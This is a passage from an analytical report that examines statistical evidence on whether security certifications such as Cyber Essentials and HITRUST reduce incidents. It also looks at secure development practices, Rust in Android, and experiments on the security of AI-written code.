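The LiteLLM compromise involved only one company, so it can't show whether certified organisations suffer fewer incidents on average. Measuring that takes figures for thousands of organisations, which few schemes publish. Two that do are Cyber Essentials, a British scheme for basic security, and HITRUST, an American certification body that began in healthcare. The UK government says organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer insurance claims. HITRUST says 99.62% of its certified environments (the systems each certificate covers) reported no breach in 2025. Neither figure shows how much of the difference certification caused.

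### Five controls and two levels of checking

Cyber Essentials grew out of an investigation of real attacks. As Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, explains, a forerunner of the NCSC studied attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of just five controls would have stopped them. The government launched a certificate for those controls in 2014 and soon required it for some public contracts. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* lists the five:

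- Firewalls filter traffic between the internet and the organisation's network.
- Secure configuration means setting up computers so that they offer attackers few ways in.
- User access control limits who can reach data and services, and how much they can do there.
- Malware protection blocks malicious software before it can cause harm.
- Security update management means installing fixes for known flaws.

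For basic Cyber Essentials certification, an organisation answers an online questionnaire, a board member signs it and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates issued between April 2024 and March 2025.

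For the company's AI assistant, these controls would deal with the outdated package and the old staff accounts. They would do little about prompt injection, because an email like the one in EchoLeak arrives by a permitted route and contains no malware. Cyber Essentials data are therefore evidence about the conventional parts of an AI system. They are still useful, because most security problems that AI developers report are conventional.

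### What the 2024 evaluation measured

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired a research company, Pye Tait Consulting, to assess the impact of Cyber Essentials. According to DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), the evaluators considered three designs. They could compare certified organisations with others that had never been certified, survey the same organisations before and after certification, or use existing statistics to estimate what would have happened without the scheme. They chose the first, partly because it was quick.

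The researchers surveyed 606 users of the scheme (532 with a current certificate and 74 whose certificate had lapsed) and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Most users received a link to an online survey from the company that had certified them, and nobody knows how many ignored it. Interviewers phoned 8,845 organisations that had never been certified and got 491 responses, and another 25 responded online. A common reason for refusing was not feeling confident enough to talk about cyber security, so the never-certified organisations that responded may have had better security than those that refused.

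The evaluators weighted the uncertified group to resemble the certified one in size and location within the UK. They lacked the resources to match the groups in other ways, such as how much each organisation already spent on security.

The bigger limitation is that the evaluation did not measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer successful attacks. DSIT explains that such attacks can be rare and that victims may not want to disclose them. The survey instead asked about confidence and awareness, and 82% of users were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. Uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security, which DSIT attributes to overconfidence. That may well be right, but certified organisations could be overconfident too.

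DSIT cites one earlier comparison of attacks, by the research company Britain Thinks. In that study, 50% of Cyber Essentials users said they had been targeted in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never had a certificate. It is more plausible that certified organisations notice more attacks, or that organisations which expect attacks are keener to get certified, than that certification doubles the risk of attack. Asking organisations how often they are attacked is therefore a poor test of a certificate.

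In the evaluation, 42% of the 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 55%, and "some" could mean four out of five. But even 29% would surprise a buyer who assumes that a company with an audited security management system has the basics in place. The result makes sense, though, because organisations choose their own controls under ISO/IEC 27001.

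### The 99% laboratory result

DSIT also relies on *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), which found that the five controls dealt with 99% of vulnerabilities. The researchers picked 200 vulnerabilities at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014, all of which an attacker could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. They interviewed four small firms, including a finance company and a hotel business, and drew a simplified model of each firm's network. They then judged on paper, without attacking any real networks, whether each vulnerability affected each network and whether the five controls would deal with it.

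Of the 200 vulnerabilities on the full list, the controls dealt with 131 completely, 61 partially and 8 not at all. The 99% figure covers only the vulnerabilities that affected the four firms, and the controls dealt with roughly a third of those only partially. In nearly all the partial cases, the firm had to wait for a supplier to release a fix. Such and colleagues point out that the firm's network stays vulnerable until then.

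The study also found that none of the vulnerabilities would have been dealt with without the controls, because it assumed that a firm without Cyber Essentials does nothing at all. The hotel business, however, already had antivirus software and installed updates automatically. Of 17 firms that answered a separate survey, a little over half already had a process for installing updates. Certification can only add the controls that a firm lacks, so its real benefit must be smaller than the difference between full protection and none.

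The researchers also left out insider attacks, attacks that trick employees, and attacks aimed at a particular firm. A follow-up paper, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019), reached a similarly favourable conclusion about remote attacks that use common tools.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, gives reasons to doubt that the controls would do as well in practice. The follow-up assumed that firms install updates promptly, which many do not. Attackers also don't pick vulnerabilities at random, and only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited. That would be 10 out of 200, and in the worst case those 10 would include all 8 that the controls can't deal with. The controls would then help with only 20% of the exploited vulnerabilities, despite helping with 96% of all 200. The real figure is probably much higher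 than 20%, but it can't be determined from the study.

The dissertation *Mind the security gap* notes high-profile compromises at British organisations that held Cyber Essentials at the time. As with LiteLLM, such cases don't show whether certification makes a compromise less likely.

### From 60% to 92% fewer insurance claims

The most quoted evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance. UK organisations with an annual turnover under £20 million can get free cyber insurance, covering up to £25,000, if they certify all of their operations. The published comparison is between certified organisations and uncertified ones with the same policy.

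The reported benefit has grown. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) described certified small and medium-sized businesses as 60% less likely to need to make an insurance claim. DSIT's evaluation reports 80% fewer claims, based on 2022 data. By November 2024 the figure was 92%, a figure Anne W attributes to the provider of the free insurance.

This comparison has two strengths. Both groups have the same policy, so the same events should count as claims. Claims are also a better measure than survey answers because they normally involve a loss, not just a suspicious email that somebody deleted.

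However, certified organisations get the insurance free, while the uncertified ones presumably paid for it, perhaps because they expected to need it. An organisation with free insurance might also forget about it, or have a second policy. *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a page from IASME, the company that runs the scheme, suggests that organisations may want to buy more cover, and some of those in DSIT's survey already had it. If one of them suffered a £200,000 loss, it would probably claim on the larger policy, and the free policy's records might show no claim.

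The number of claims may also be small, and neither the government nor the insurer seems to have published it. The review in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* cites another insurer, At-Bay, whose customers had a claims frequency of 0.12%. At that rate, 10,000 uncertified organisations would make 12 claims. If 10,000 certified organisations made one claim, that would be 92% fewer, and two claims would be 83% fewer. The British policy may attract many more claims than this, but without the counts, outsiders can't tell whether the rise from 80% to 92% reflects better security or chance affecting one or two claims.

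The UK government has treated the figure as conclusive. Its February 2026 press release *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* said that certified organisations had made 92% fewer claims "last year", "proving it works". The same percentage had been in circulation since 2024, so either the new result was identical or the press release presented an old figure as last year's.

The government has no better figure. A member of Parliament asked how many organisations had reported incidents in the past year and how many of those had already adopted Cyber Essentials. The minister, Narayan (2025), replied that the government knows which organisations have certificates but has no data on whether they reported an incident, and then cited the 92% figure.

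### How selection can look like protection

Even perfect claims data would not remove the selection effect. Suppose there are two kinds of firm. Careful firms make an insurance claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 5%. The certificate does nothing, but careful firms are more likely to get one, so 90% of certified firms are careful, compared with 20% of uncertified firms. Out of 1,000 firms in each group, the results would be:

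| Group | Claims from careful firms | Claims from careless firms | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 9 (from 900 firms) | 5 (from 100 firms) | 1.4% |
| Uncertified | 2 (from 200 firms) | 40 (from 800 firms) | 4.2% |

Certified firms would make 67% fewer claims even though the certificate had prevented no incidents, and a press release giving that figure would be accurate.

In this example, however, selection alone could not produce the full 92% reduction. Careless firms claim five times as often as careful ones, so even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless, the apparent reduction would be only 80%. For selection alone to produce 92%, careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often. That seems like a lot, so the 92% is at least some evidence that the certificate helps, unless the free insurance hides claims in the ways described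 above.

Selection and a real effect can also combine. If certification halved claims at every certified firm, their claim rate in the example would fall from 1.4% to 0.7%, and the apparent reduction would be 83%. Certification would have to prevent about three-quarters of claims for the apparent reduction to reach 92%. In both cases, a buyer who saw only the headline figure would overestimate the benefit.

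The evaluation suggests that certified organisations are probably not a random sample of British businesses. Users rated how fully they would have adopted each of the five controls without ever getting certified, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. DSIT suspects that some users overstated their answers, which seems likely. But users were also more likely to follow another security scheme or standard (47%, compared with 28% of organisations that had never been certified).

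Other differences could hide a real benefit. Larger firms are more likely to have a certificate, and they also tend to make more claims. According to DSIT, about 31% of large private businesses had Cyber Essentials, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. Some firms also certify because a customer insists. The most common main reason users gave for first getting certified was a government contract requirement (35%). It is hard to tell whether companies that sell to the government are more careful than average or more attractive to attackers.

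Investors may care about those contracts as well. *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) found that the share prices of large British companies tended to rise after they got Cyber Essentials, while those of an international sample of companies fell after ISO/IEC 27001 certification. ISO/IEC 27001 is the more thorough certificate, so it is unlikely to have made companies less secure. Share prices reflect what investors expect of costs and future sales, so they are a poor guide to which certificate prevents more incidents.

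A mandate reduces the selection problem because careless firms have to take part too. The wealth manager St James's Place required Cyber Essentials Plus, the level of the scheme at which assessors test systems, across its network of more than 2,800 partner businesses. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* quotes the company reporting "around 80% reduction in cyber security incidents". This is arguably better evidence than the insurance figure.

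But it is a comparison over time with no control group. Companies often tighten their rules after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be better whatever they do. St James's Place may also have introduced other safeguards at the same time. A fall from 500 incidents to 100 would be much more convincing than a fall from 5 to 1, and IASME's summary doesn't give the counts.

### HITRUST's AI certificate and its 97% coverage

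HITRUST certifies organisations against its own catalogue of requirements. Its *Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes three levels of certification. The entry-level e1 has 43 requirements, the i1 has 182, and the r2, which HITRUST tailors to an organisation's risks, averaged 387 requirements in 2025. An outside assessor scores the organisation, and HITRUST reviews the assessment before it issues a certificate.

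This second review is an advantage over SOC 2, where the firm that does the audit also issues the report. In 2025 HITRUST sent 14.2% of submissions back to the assessor because of possible quality problems. A central reviewer who sees every assessment should also be better able to notice copied conclusions like those alleged in the Delve case.

The AI Security Certification covers AI systems in use. It adds as many as 44 requirements to one of these assessments, depending on an analysis of the system's risks. The company in the running example could therefore have its assistant assessed for ordinary weaknesses, such as poorly managed accounts, and for AI-specific ones in the same process.

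In April 2026 HITRUST (2026) announced that this certification had "over 97% coverage" of the AI attack techniques HITRUST had observed in the first quarter. Its analysts had reviewed 259 breaches, 4,761 articles about threats and almost 400,000 indicators of attack techniques. They use MITRE's catalogues of attack techniques and match each technique to requirements that should help against it. One observed technique was exploiting an AI agent's tools to steal data, the kind of attack the company should worry about.

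Coverage of 97% means that nearly every technique on the list has at least one matching requirement, not that the certificate stops 97% of attacks, as a customer might assume. A requirement to filter incoming text for hidden instructions would cover prompt injection whether the filter caught 99% of injections or 30%. EchoLeak got past defences that would have scored well on such a list.

HITRUST's figures show that coverage of attack techniques is a loose measure of protection. HITRUST credits one e1 requirement, a review of all accounts and privileges at least once a year, with covering 30.6% of techniques. The review is sensible, but nobody would expect it to stop nearly a third of attacks. The e1 as a whole covers 98.19% of techniques with 43 requirements, while the r2 covers 100% with several hundred. If coverage measured protection, almost all the extra work for an r2 certificate would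 be wasted.

Coverage is still worth checking, because a standard with no requirement for a common attack has an obvious gap. HITRUST looks for such gaps every quarter, much more often than most standards bodies do. But good coverage is evidence that the standard names relevant controls, not that certified systems suffer fewer incidents.

### The 99.62% breach-free rate

HITRUST's other figure does measure an outcome, the share of certified environments that reported a breach. It was 0.38% in 2025, down from 0.59% in 2024 and 0.64% in both 2023 and 2022. HITRUST deserves credit for publishing this every year. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 have no central body that collects such data, so their customers have no equivalent figures to assess.

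HITRUST finds out about breaches in three ways. Certified organisations have a contractual duty to report them, assessors ask about them one year into a two-year r2 certificate, and HITRUST searches public sources for unreported breaches. Self-reporting relies on organisations being honest, and the searches only find breaches that become public. The one-year check does not apply to e1 and i1 certificates, which make up about a third of active certificates. Some breaches go unnoticed for months, so the figure for 2025 may rise as organisations discover them.

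The real trouble starts when HITRUST compares its rate with surveys in which 40% or more of organisations reported a breach. It cites four such surveys, by the UK government, KPMG, the polling company Talker Research and the insurer Munich Re. HITRUST concludes that the gap "suggests" its kind of certification materially reduces the likelihood of a breach, and elsewhere in the report it calls its results "statistically proven". As HITRUST describes them, the surveys measured quite different things:

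| Source | Who or what it covers | What counts | Period | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | Certified environments | A breach of the certified environment | 2025 | 0.38% |
| UK government | UK businesses | A breach or attack | 12 months | 43% |
| KPMG | Companies with revenue above $1 billion | An attack that led to a breach | "Recent" | 40% |
| Talker Research | Companies of US security executives and managers | A data breach | Not given | 43% |
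| Munich Re | Companies interviewed | A cybersecurity breach | Not given | 47% |

The UK survey counts attacks as well as breaches, so a business can be among the 43% even if the attack failed. Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. In another British survey, which the government cited in its February 2026 press release, 82% of medium and large businesses had suffered a cyber incident in the past year.

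The period matters as well, because Talker Research's figure covers companies that "have experienced" a data breach, apparently at any time. If 5% of companies suffered a breach each year, independently of earlier breaches, 40% would have had at least one within ten years. A yearly rate of 5% is still much higher than 0.38%, but by a factor of 13 instead of 100.

Much of the remaining gap could come from comparing part of a company with the whole company. A HITRUST certificate covers a defined environment, which might be a single product. Suppose a company has 20 separate systems, each with a 2.5% chance of a breach in a given year. About 40% of such companies would have at least one breach that year. If each company certified one system and the certificate had no effect, 97.5% of certified environments would still be breach-free. LiteLLM could have counted as breach-free in March 2026 if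 it had held a certificate for its hosted service alone.

Selection would affect this comparison too. An r2 assessment is expensive and demanding, so organisations that get through one probably had good security already. HITRUST does have a comparison group, which IBM's breach figures lacked, but the group differs too much from HITRUST's customers to be very useful.

HITRUST's second comparison uses the US government's public list of healthcare breaches. The list gained 710 breaches in 2025, and none of the 50 largest happened in a HITRUST-certified environment. This comparison is better than the first because the breaches are real and all from one industry. But how strong the evidence is depends on the share of American healthcare that HITRUST certifies, which HITRUST doesn't give in the report. If certified environments were 2% of the potential targets and no safer than the rest, there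 would be a 36% chance of finding none in the top 50. At 5%, the chance would be about 8%.

The fall in the breach rate from 0.59% to 0.38% is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of environments. If there were 2,000, the fall would be from about 12 breaches to 8, which could easily be luck. The mix of customers is also changing, with 68% of new customers choosing the entry-level certificate in 2025, up from 48% in 2023. HITRUST could help by publishing the number of breaches and environments at each level. If r2 environments were breached less often than similar e1 environments, that would be some evidence for the longer list of requirements. HITRUST doesn't seem to have published a separate breach rate for systems with the AI certificate either.

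### Which controls go with fewer incidents

Certification presumably prevents incidents by getting firms to adopt better controls, so it matters which controls work. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviews 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academics, that compared the security of real organisations with later outcomes ranging from insurance claims to infected devices.

Reducing the "attack surface" came out first. This means giving attackers fewer ways in, for example by closing unused network ports and switching off services that nobody needs. The speed at which organisations install security updates came second. The insurance broker Marsh compared its clients' answers to a questionnaire with their claims, and the review reports these results:

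| Control | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening (removing unneeded features and settings) | 5.58 |
| Managing administrators' access | 2.92 |
| Monitoring computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

This evidence suggests that the British scheme chose its controls well. Its five controls include firewalls and secure configuration, which both reduce the attack surface, and security updates. The closest thing to a test of a whole package of controls is an Israeli survey. Organisations that used six easy controls, including prompt updates and a strong password policy, were less likely to report an attack in the past year (42%, compared with 80%). The difference is large, but the organisations self-reported both their controls and the attacks.

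Multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity such as a code from an app, surprisingly had the weakest effect of the 11 controls that Marsh tested, even though a Microsoft study found that it cut the risk of account takeover by 99%. One possible explanation in the review is that companies apply it inconsistently. The company in the running example might require a code from every employee but not from the service account that its assistant uses. An attacker could then get in through that account, yet the company could still truthfully report on a questionnaire that it uses multi-factor authentication.

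For this reason, the review concludes that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. If so, an assessor who tests a sample of systems, as in Cyber Essentials Plus, should be more useful than one who reads a questionnaire. The review also argues that rules mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. That seems too strong, because few of the studies were designed to test cause and effect, and the experience of St James's Place is weak evidence against it.

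The studies have the same selection problem as the certificates. None was a randomised trial, and most found only correlations. In one, organisations with multi-factor authentication were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69% paid, compared with 81%). Multi-factor authentication doesn't help restore encrypted files, so these organisations were probably better prepared in general. Marsh's figures don't adjust for such differences, and the 5.58 for hardening may partly reflect the kind of company that hardens its systems.

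An organisation's size can also outweigh other factors. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains that a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security measures explained only another 3%. A comparison of certified and uncertified firms that ignores size could therefore mostly measure differences in size.

Researchers also tend to study what they can see from outside, such as open ports, because internal controls are harder to observe. None of the controls in the ranking is specific to AI, so it can't be used to judge whether filtering prompts or limiting an agent's tools prevents incidents. The absence of these controls doesn't mean they are useless.

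### Studies that could measure the effect

A better study would compare organisations that were alike before certification. There are at least three ways to do this, and a lottery helps with two of them.

The first is staggered adoption. A large company that requires its suppliers to get certified can rarely process them all at once, so it could choose at random which go first. St James's Place could have had a random 1,400 of its partner businesses certify in the first year and the other 1,400 in the second, so all of them would still have ended up certified. If the first group had far fewer incidents during the first year, the difference could not be explained by more careful firms or a lucky year, because both groups would have had the same mix of firms and been compared over the same year. According to DSIT, 15% of Cyber Essentials users already require the certificate from their suppliers,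 so there should be more chances to do this.

The second is to assign audits at random. IASME could pick 5,000 organisations that are renewing the basic certificate and offer half of them the Plus tests for free. Researchers would compare all the organisations that got the offer, including those that declined it, with those that did not. Leaving out the ones that declined would reintroduce selection bias. The study would measure what independent testing adds to a questionnaire, which is also useful for AI certification because schemes differ so much in how rigorously they test.

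The third needs a pass mark rather than a lottery. HITRUST requires a score of at least 83 in every area for an e1 or i1 certificate, and 62 for an r2. A firm whose weakest area scores 61 is probably much like one whose weakest area scores 63, but only the second gets an r2 certificate. Comparing their later incidents would show the effect of the certificate on firms near the pass mark.

However, firms on either side of the line have prepared for the same assessment, so they may have nearly the same controls. The study would then find no effect even if the preparation had prevented many incidents. Firms may also fix a weak area before they submit their final scores, in which case those just above the line would be the more determined ones. Finally, few firms score near the line. The average r2 score is about 74, and the averages for the other two levels are above 97.

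All three designs need many firms, because serious incidents are rare. The usual formula for the number of firms in each group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly incident rates without and with certification. The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the part in square brackets is 0.0295 and the square of the difference is 0.0001, so each group needs about 2,300 firms.

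| Yearly rate without certification | Yearly rate with it | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | About 720 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 0.38% | 0.19% | Just over 12,300 |
| 0.12% | 0.06% | About 39,000 |

The first row shows an 80% reduction, like the one St James's Place reported. With 1,400 businesses in each group, its network would have been large enough to confirm that reduction from a starting rate of 2%, but too small to detect a 50% reduction. The third row uses HITRUST's 2025 breach rate as the starting rate, and the last row uses At-Bay's claims frequency. Even Cyber Essentials, which issues about 37,000 basic certificates a year, would be too small for a study that needed 39,000 organisations per group.

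These numbers also hold only if incidents happen independently. If one flaw in a popular product hits 50 firms in the same week, those 50 incidents provide less information than 50 separate attacks would, so the study needs more firms. This problem would be severe for AI products that share a model.

Researchers can study fewer firms if they follow them for several years or count smaller incidents, such as stolen passwords. They would need even fewer firms if they counted vulnerabilities, although fewer vulnerabilities do not always mean fewer incidents. They should measure the outcome the same way in certified and uncertified firms, for example through an outside monitoring service. Otherwise certified firms may look worse just because they detect more problems.

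The cheapest way to improve the evidence would be to use existing insurance records instead of running a trial. A large insurer could look up its business customers on IASME's public search page for current Cyber Essentials certificates, then compare the claims of certified and uncertified firms of the same size and industry, all of which had chosen and paid for their policies. Careful firms would still be more likely to have certificates, but the insurer could also check how often the certified firms claimed before certification. If their claims were already low, the certificate explains little of the difference.

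## Experiments on secure development and AI-written code

Flaws in code are much more common than serious incidents, so a study of 50 programs can sometimes show whether a recommended practice reduces the number of flaws. The oldest evidence comes from companies that changed how they wrote software and counted the flaws before and after.

### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Worms spread through Microsoft's products in 2001, and in January 2002 the company's chairman, Bill Gates, told staff to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months so that developers could take security training and search the code for flaws. In 2004 it made a fixed process, the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for its main products. Teams had to model threats, run automated code analysis, test with malformed input and pass a final security review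 before release. The SSDF recommends most of the same practices.

Microsoft later published two comparisons of products from before and after the change:

| Before | After | Period counted | Fall in disclosed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP: 119 | Windows Vista: 66 | First year on sale | 45% |
| SQL Server 2000: 34 | SQL Server 2005: 3 | First three years on sale | 91% |

These differences are too large to be luck, but other things changed besides the lifecycle. Many companies stayed with XP during Vista's first year, so criminals and researchers had less reason to study Vista. SQL Server 2000 got extra attention after the Slammer worm spread through it in January 2003. But far more people were looking for flaws in 2007 than in 2002, which should have made Vista look worse. Microsoft also chose which products to compare, and it had little reason to publicise a product that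 the lifecycle had not improved.

In 2019 the Microsoft engineer Matt Miller reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year were memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. That share had barely changed in more than a decade, so Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle may have reduced the number of flaws without changing which kind was most common.

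In 2023 attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of US officials. A US government review board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle mainly covers how developers write code, but many of the failures in 2023 were in how the company managed its keys and monitored for intruders.

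### Android's move to memory-safe languages

To tackle memory-safety errors in Android, Google decided to write new code in Rust, a newer programming language, and leave most of the old code alone. Much of Android's core is written in C and C++, which rely on the programmer to prevent these errors. If a programmer reserves space for 200 characters and the program copies in 300, the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the device. Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could make this kind of error.

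By late 2022 about 21% of the new low-level code in Android 13 was in Rust, and Google (2022) had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's 1.5 million lines of Rust code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all new Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, according to Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025). Because the count fell by more than three-quarters, an increase in other flaws can't be the only reason the share fell.

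*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust with that in C and C++. Google had about 5 million lines of Rust in Android and had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million lines in Google's historical data for C and C++.

A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. The usual 95% upper limit for a count of one is between five and six, which would still leave Rust with about 900 times fewer flaws per line than C and C++. People have also had much longer to search the old code, but even if they had found only 1% of the memory-safety flaws in the Rust code and every one in the C and C++ code, Rust would still have 50 times fewer per line.

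It is harder to say how much of the fall from 223 to under 50 is due to Rust. Old C and C++ code tends to have fewer flaws than new code, presumably because people gradually find and fix them, so the total would have fallen even if Google had just stopped adding features. But Google kept adding features, and it could leave the old code to mature because so much of the new code was in Rust. Better automated testing probably helped too. Android's hardened memory allocator, which made the one Rust flaw impossible to exploit, probably explains little of the fall, since Google says it still publishes sufficiently severe flaws even if the allocator would have blocked them.

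Vander Stoep reports that medium and large changes in Rust were about a quarter as likely to need reversing as similar changes in C++, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Selection bias is less of a problem in this comparison than with certificates, because many of the same engineers write both languages, but teams may still have picked Rust for the projects that suited it.

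An auditor can easily check this practice by looking at which language a supplier uses for new code. It would do less for the company's AI assistant. Many AI applications are written in Python, which is already memory-safe, although Python programs often call libraries written in C or C++. Rust also doesn't prevent a program from showing the finance folder to the wrong employee.

### How often AI-written code can be attacked

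Developers increasingly have AI write their code, which makes controlled experiments much cheaper. A researcher can give a model the same task twice, once with security requirements and once without, and keep everything else the same.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) runs its experiments on two public collections of tasks. DualGauge has short Python tasks, and a language model judges from the test results whether each program is secure. Each BaxBench task is to write the complete server side of a web application, which is then tested for functionality and subjected to real attacks.

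Without security requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 59 DualGauge programs, 33 of which failed at least one security test. Farinha ran 28 BaxBench scenarios three times, once with Claude Opus 4.5 and twice with Opus 4.7. The 84 runs produced 73 working programs, and an attack succeeded against 22 of them (30%).

The 30% may well be too low for these models, because BaxBench runs only one to four attacks on each program and covers 13 types of weakness. Newer models may do better. The experiment also has no human programmers for comparison, so it can't show whether AI makes software less secure.

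### Giving the model security requirements

An AI model might write insecure code because it doesn't know how to do better, or because nobody told it what was required. Farinha suspected that the second reason explains part of the problem. In the experiment, a program compared each task with a catalogue of security requirements and gave the AI model those that seemed relevant, such as checking all input from outside, without example code. The requirements come from Farinha's own manual. In *AppSec Core*, Farinha (2026) describes checking the manual's underlying model of security work against 31 outside sources, including the SSDF and the Cyber Resilience Act. The experiment is therefore a fair test of something close to what frameworks recommend.

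On DualGauge the results were:

| Programs, out of 59 | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every security test | 26 | 46 |
| Passed every functional test | 25 | 20 |
| Passed both | 12 | 18 |

The security gain is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Farinha had named a different result in advance as the main one, the gain in programs that passed every test, and that gain could be due to chance.

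The judge is another weakness. It marked two programs as passing every security test even though they had not run as intended. Another test requested the quadrillionth Fibonacci number. The judge passed both versions of the program, although the one written with requirements rejected the request at once and the other ran until the system stopped it after 60 seconds.

BaxBench avoids this problem because its attacks either work or fail. Farinha also tried a prompt that named the exact weaknesses the attacks would target, which no real developer could write. Adding up the three runs gives:

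| Programs, out of 84 | No requirements | Requirements from the catalogue | Tested weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 73 | 58 | 67 |
| Working, and no attack succeeded | 51 | 49 | 58 |
| Working, but an attack succeeded | 22 | 9 | 9 |

In Farinha's headline BaxBench result, from the run with Opus 4.5, the requirements raised the secure share of working programs from 65% to 86%, partly because fewer programs worked. Over all three runs, slightly fewer programs both worked and resisted the attacks with the requirements than without them. A company that discarded every broken program would have about as many secure ones either way, but it would unknowingly deploy 9 vulnerable programs with the requirements, compared with 22 without them. The runs used the same 28 scenarios, so these totals are less certain than if they came from 84 separate tasks.

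Much of the lost function came from code that was stricter than the tests. In the Opus 4.5 run, six programs failed with the requirements but worked without them. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Three others were also too strict for the tests, and two contained ordinary mistakes. Most people would call the password rule an improvement, but another program rejected any request with an unexpected extra field, which could break a customer's existing software.

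Farinha wrote the manual, built the program that selects the requirements and judged why each failure happened. But BaxBench's own published results also support the idea that models can often write secure code when asked. Naming the tested weaknesses raised the share of Opus 4.5's programs that were both correct and secure from 56% to 69%.

### Generic and tailored requirements

In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026) asked whether a general security standard is enough. They had GPT-5.3-Codex build the server software for a tennis court booking system under three conditions, and ran 221 hidden tests on each result. In the first condition, the model got only the functional specification. In the second, it also got the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a widely used list of security requirements for applications. In the third,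 it got a security model written for this booking system instead of ASVS.

They repeated each condition three times and reported the most common number of failures:

| Failed tests | No security requirements | ASVS | Tailored security model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Checking of input | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Permissions and administrator accounts | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Matching the specified interface | 13 | 13 | 14 |
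| Everything else | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 42 | 36 |

ASVS reduced failures by 16%, and the tailored model reduced them by 28%. Many failures are not vulnerabilities, since a program can fail an interface test by returning an error message in the wrong format. Without the interface tests, there were 37 failures with neither aid, 29 with ASVS and 22 with the tailored model, so the tailored model reduced the remaining failures by about 40%.

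The difference between ASVS and the tailored model makes sense. ASVS covers access control in general, but not rules specific to this application, such as limiting a manager to certain courts or preventing anyone from demoting the last administrator.

The totals barely varied across the three repetitions, at 50, 50 and 48 without security requirements and 36, 37 and 36 with the tailored security model. This shows that the coding model behaves consistently on this one application, but banks or hospitals might not see the same improvement. The people who proposed the method also evaluated it. If they had the same dangers in mind when they designed the security model and the tests, the tailored condition had an advantage, even though the coding model never saw the tests.

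A certification auditor should therefore ask for more than a copy of a general standard. The company in the running example might give its coding model all of ASVS and still get an assistant that lets a former project member search the project's folder. Someone has to write down that access ends when a person leaves the project. An auditor could look for such rules, then test whether the assistant follows them, using accounts the developers have not seen. Testing matters because even the best version of the booking system failed 36 tests.

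### What a machine-checked proof covers

The evidence so far concerns whether good practices tend to produce better code. A mathematical proof is direct evidence about one particular program, regardless of how careful its developers were.

Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

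Anthropic and Theorem started from fuzzing, in which a small test program feeds a library huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing can find flaws but can't show that none remain. They turned existing fuzz tests into precise statements of roughly the form "for every input below this size, the program exits normally". Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and a separate program, the proof checker Rocq, checked every step. If a bug made a statement false, the bug had to be fixed before the statement could be proved.

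EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed internal checks in 239 test programs for all inputs under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never try them all.

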